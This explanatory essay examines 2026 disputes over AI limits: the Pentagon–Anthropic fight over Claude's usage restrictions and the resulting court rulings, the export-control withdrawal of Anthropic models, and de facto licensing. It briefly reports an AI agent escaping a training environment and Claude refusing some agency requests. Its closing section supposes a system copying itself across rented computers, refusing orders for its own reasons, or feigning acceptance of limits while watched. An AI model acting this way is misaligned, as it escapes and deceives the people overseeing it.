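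One proposal is for developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it doesn't directly show whether an AI could deceive its monitors or win a war.

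Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They do want the rules to be shared, so that cautious developers don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it.

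## What happened when a government and a developer disagreed about limits on use?

The US government clashed with AI developers twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. In June the government wanted tighter limits on who could use the newest models. The first dispute produced a long court record that shows in unusual detail who held which powers over a working system.

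### What the contract allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, separate software monitors for harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and customers agree to a usage policy.

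Claude Gov had a much weaker second layer. Its monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't stop any requests. The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so Claude was never a defence-only AI. The policy still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

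Lin described the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an officer had ignored the policy, the company would have found out only if someone disclosed it.

### What each side demanded

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was preparing to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

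Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk.

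Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that time. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

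OpenAI's deal supports the view that competition limits a developer's power. Anthropic could withhold Claude, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. The events fit Bill Hibbard's prediction of a government takeover less well, because the government threatened something close to a takeover but then pushed Anthropic away.

### Who could change Claude?

The government's legal case depended on whether Anthropic could tamper with a system the military relied on. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

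Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it has delivered a model it can't change it, shut it down or read the Pentagon's requests. To alter anything, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they accept it. By August the government had largely dropped its claim about hidden access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

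The Pentagon could therefore instruct, run and switch off the copy it had, while Anthropic kept the power to train the next model. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, thought this remaining power mattered because the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A buyer can keep an old model it trusts, but AI improves so quickly that the old model soon becomes a poor one.

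The Pentagon was in much the same position as a rival state judging a defence-only AI that it did not train. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large model on the market is equally a black box, so this can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one supplier.

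The government pointed to three episodes that were specific to Anthropic:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.
- An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connect this with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.
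- Michael recalled that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits.

The telephone call is the government's best example. During a missile attack, officers might have only minutes to find somebody at Anthropic who could give approval. But Lin found no evidence that the company had wanted any other part in operational decisions.

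### Two laws and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed the decision. One law, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled on 27 August that the law refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She struck down the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

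The other law, from 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person". On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears in a list that includes sabotage, and that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor who honestly enforces restrictions it has disclosed.

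The majority's reading could make it difficult to sell the Pentagon a defence-only AI, which would refuse some orders by design. If a supplier's motive doesn't matter, the Pentagon could treat the refusal itself as a supply chain risk, even if the developer had fully explained it in advance. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the judges were worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The problem would largely disappear if the Pentagon had asked for the restriction, but then the restriction would last only as long as the Pentagon wanted it.

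The exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force at the last report. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the rehearing, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

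### Who should decide on military use?

The government argues that decisions about war belong to officials whom voters can remove. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) put it more carefully, saying that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If companies kept such vetoes, an army that bought AI from five of them might have to learn five sets of rules that no legislature had approved.

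This is a strong argument about who should make the final decision, but "all lawful uses" restrains a government only as far as the law does. Directive 3000.09 does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and the executive is the first to decide what the law allows.

Anthropic objects to autonomous warfare and mass surveillance for different reasons. It objects to autonomous warfare because it judges from tests that the model isn't reliable enough yet, and the developer probably knows more about this than the customer does. The same reasoning would oblige Anthropic to lift the limit once a model became reliable, and Amodei has said that democracies might eventually need autonomous weapons. Anthropic objects to mass surveillance on principle, as a violation of fundamental rights. Better test results would not remove that objection, and a company has no special expertise on questions of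 principle.

But a supplier doesn't need special expertise to turn down a job. Even Lin, who ruled against the government on most points, accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond the law, but acknowledged that from the government's point of view there were real questions about Claude's reliability. Simply ceasing to do business would have respected both sides' claims. The two courts disagreed about whether the government could go further. Lin thought normal purchasing powers were enough to remove Claude, whereas the appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of it.

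### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June

Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. Developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to qualify. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, adds that the government could have access to such models up to 30 days before release.

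Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version based on it. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as the start of a new policy. The department used export controls, which let it require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. A company that sells access over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, which is probably why Anthropic had to withdraw the models for everyone.

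On 26 June Anthropic said Commerce had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations, and both models returned on 1 July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to the analysis firm Stratfor, OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". No public order appears to have compelled OpenAI to do so.

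In February the government argued that a developer's restrictions made Claude unsafe to rely on. In June it acted because it thought the developer's restrictions on Fable 5 were not enough. These positions are compatible if the principle is that the government decides how strict the limits are.

### When does a voluntary scheme become a licence?

The executive order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. Lawfare's October article nevertheless calls the result licensing in practice, and several other commentators agree. They argue that a developer that releases a powerful model without asking may have to withdraw it a few days later, after customers have built products on it. A prudent developer will therefore ask first and wait for an answer, which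 gives the government the same power a licensing law would.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument when Trump signed the order, and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Two cases within a month barely amount to a system, but the GPT-5.6 case is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that officials were only pursuing their quarrel with Anthropic.

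The scheme lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable. A company that applies to sell a new medicine can normally read the criteria, expect a decision and appeal against it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished its framework for AI in early August but declined to publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Anthropic's positions in the two disputes are consistent, because a company can accept that the state may forbid a sale and still refuse to make one.

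Two other documents from 2026 are relevant to who may set limits. Trump's June memorandum on military AI requires systems to be steerable and controllable, and the Pentagon could cite this against a supplier whose model refuses orders if commanders can't override the refusal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, consists of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord leaves developers to run their own controls, although after the events of June they may doubt that such commitments are fully voluntary.

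### Which limits gave way?

| | Contractual limits | Trained limits | Legal power | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military use of Claude** | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Refusals that the government said had blocked some tasks | Two supply chain laws | Anthropic dropped most contractual limits, kept the last two and lost the customer |
| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | Anthropic's terms for users | Safeguards that didn't satisfy the government | Export controls | Anthropic's decision to release them |
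| **GPT-5.6** | OpenAI's terms for users | OpenAI's own safeguards | Apparently none, only a request | OpenAI's plan for a wider release |

The contractual limits were the easiest to bargain away, but the two that Anthropic kept gave it a reason to refuse openly. Responding took the government some effort and involved going to court. Legal power was the strongest of the three, but it also worked against the government, because Lin used it to block the broadest measures against Anthropic.

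The record describes no attempt by the government to retrain a model, so the February dispute provides little evidence about how long a trained rule would last if someone hostile controlled the model. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't monitor or switch off, but it still needed Anthropic's cooperation to get new versions. A government with its own AI researchers, or one content to keep using an old model, would need that cooperation much less.

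### If the system were more capable than its overseers

Everyone involved in these disputes could assume that the models would stay where people had put them. The order to withdraw Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could cut off its users. An order to the developer would not stop an AGI that had copied itself on to thousands of rented computers.

The Pentagon could also do without Claude. Early in March it told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and other companies were ready to sell it similar models. If one developer had a system far ahead of all others, the government would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or simply take the weights, and the company would have far more power to dictate terms. Neither outcome can be inferred from what happened in 2026, because several firms then had models of similar ability.

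Nobody had to consider what Claude would do about the dispute, either. The judges were worried about an AI that refuses a lawful order because its developer taught it to. The Pentagon can deal with that problem by negotiating with the developer, suing it or replacing it. An AI more capable than its overseers might refuse an order for reasons that neither the Pentagon nor the developer had chosen, or pretend to accept new limits while people were watching. Changing the developer's contract would not change that system's behaviour.
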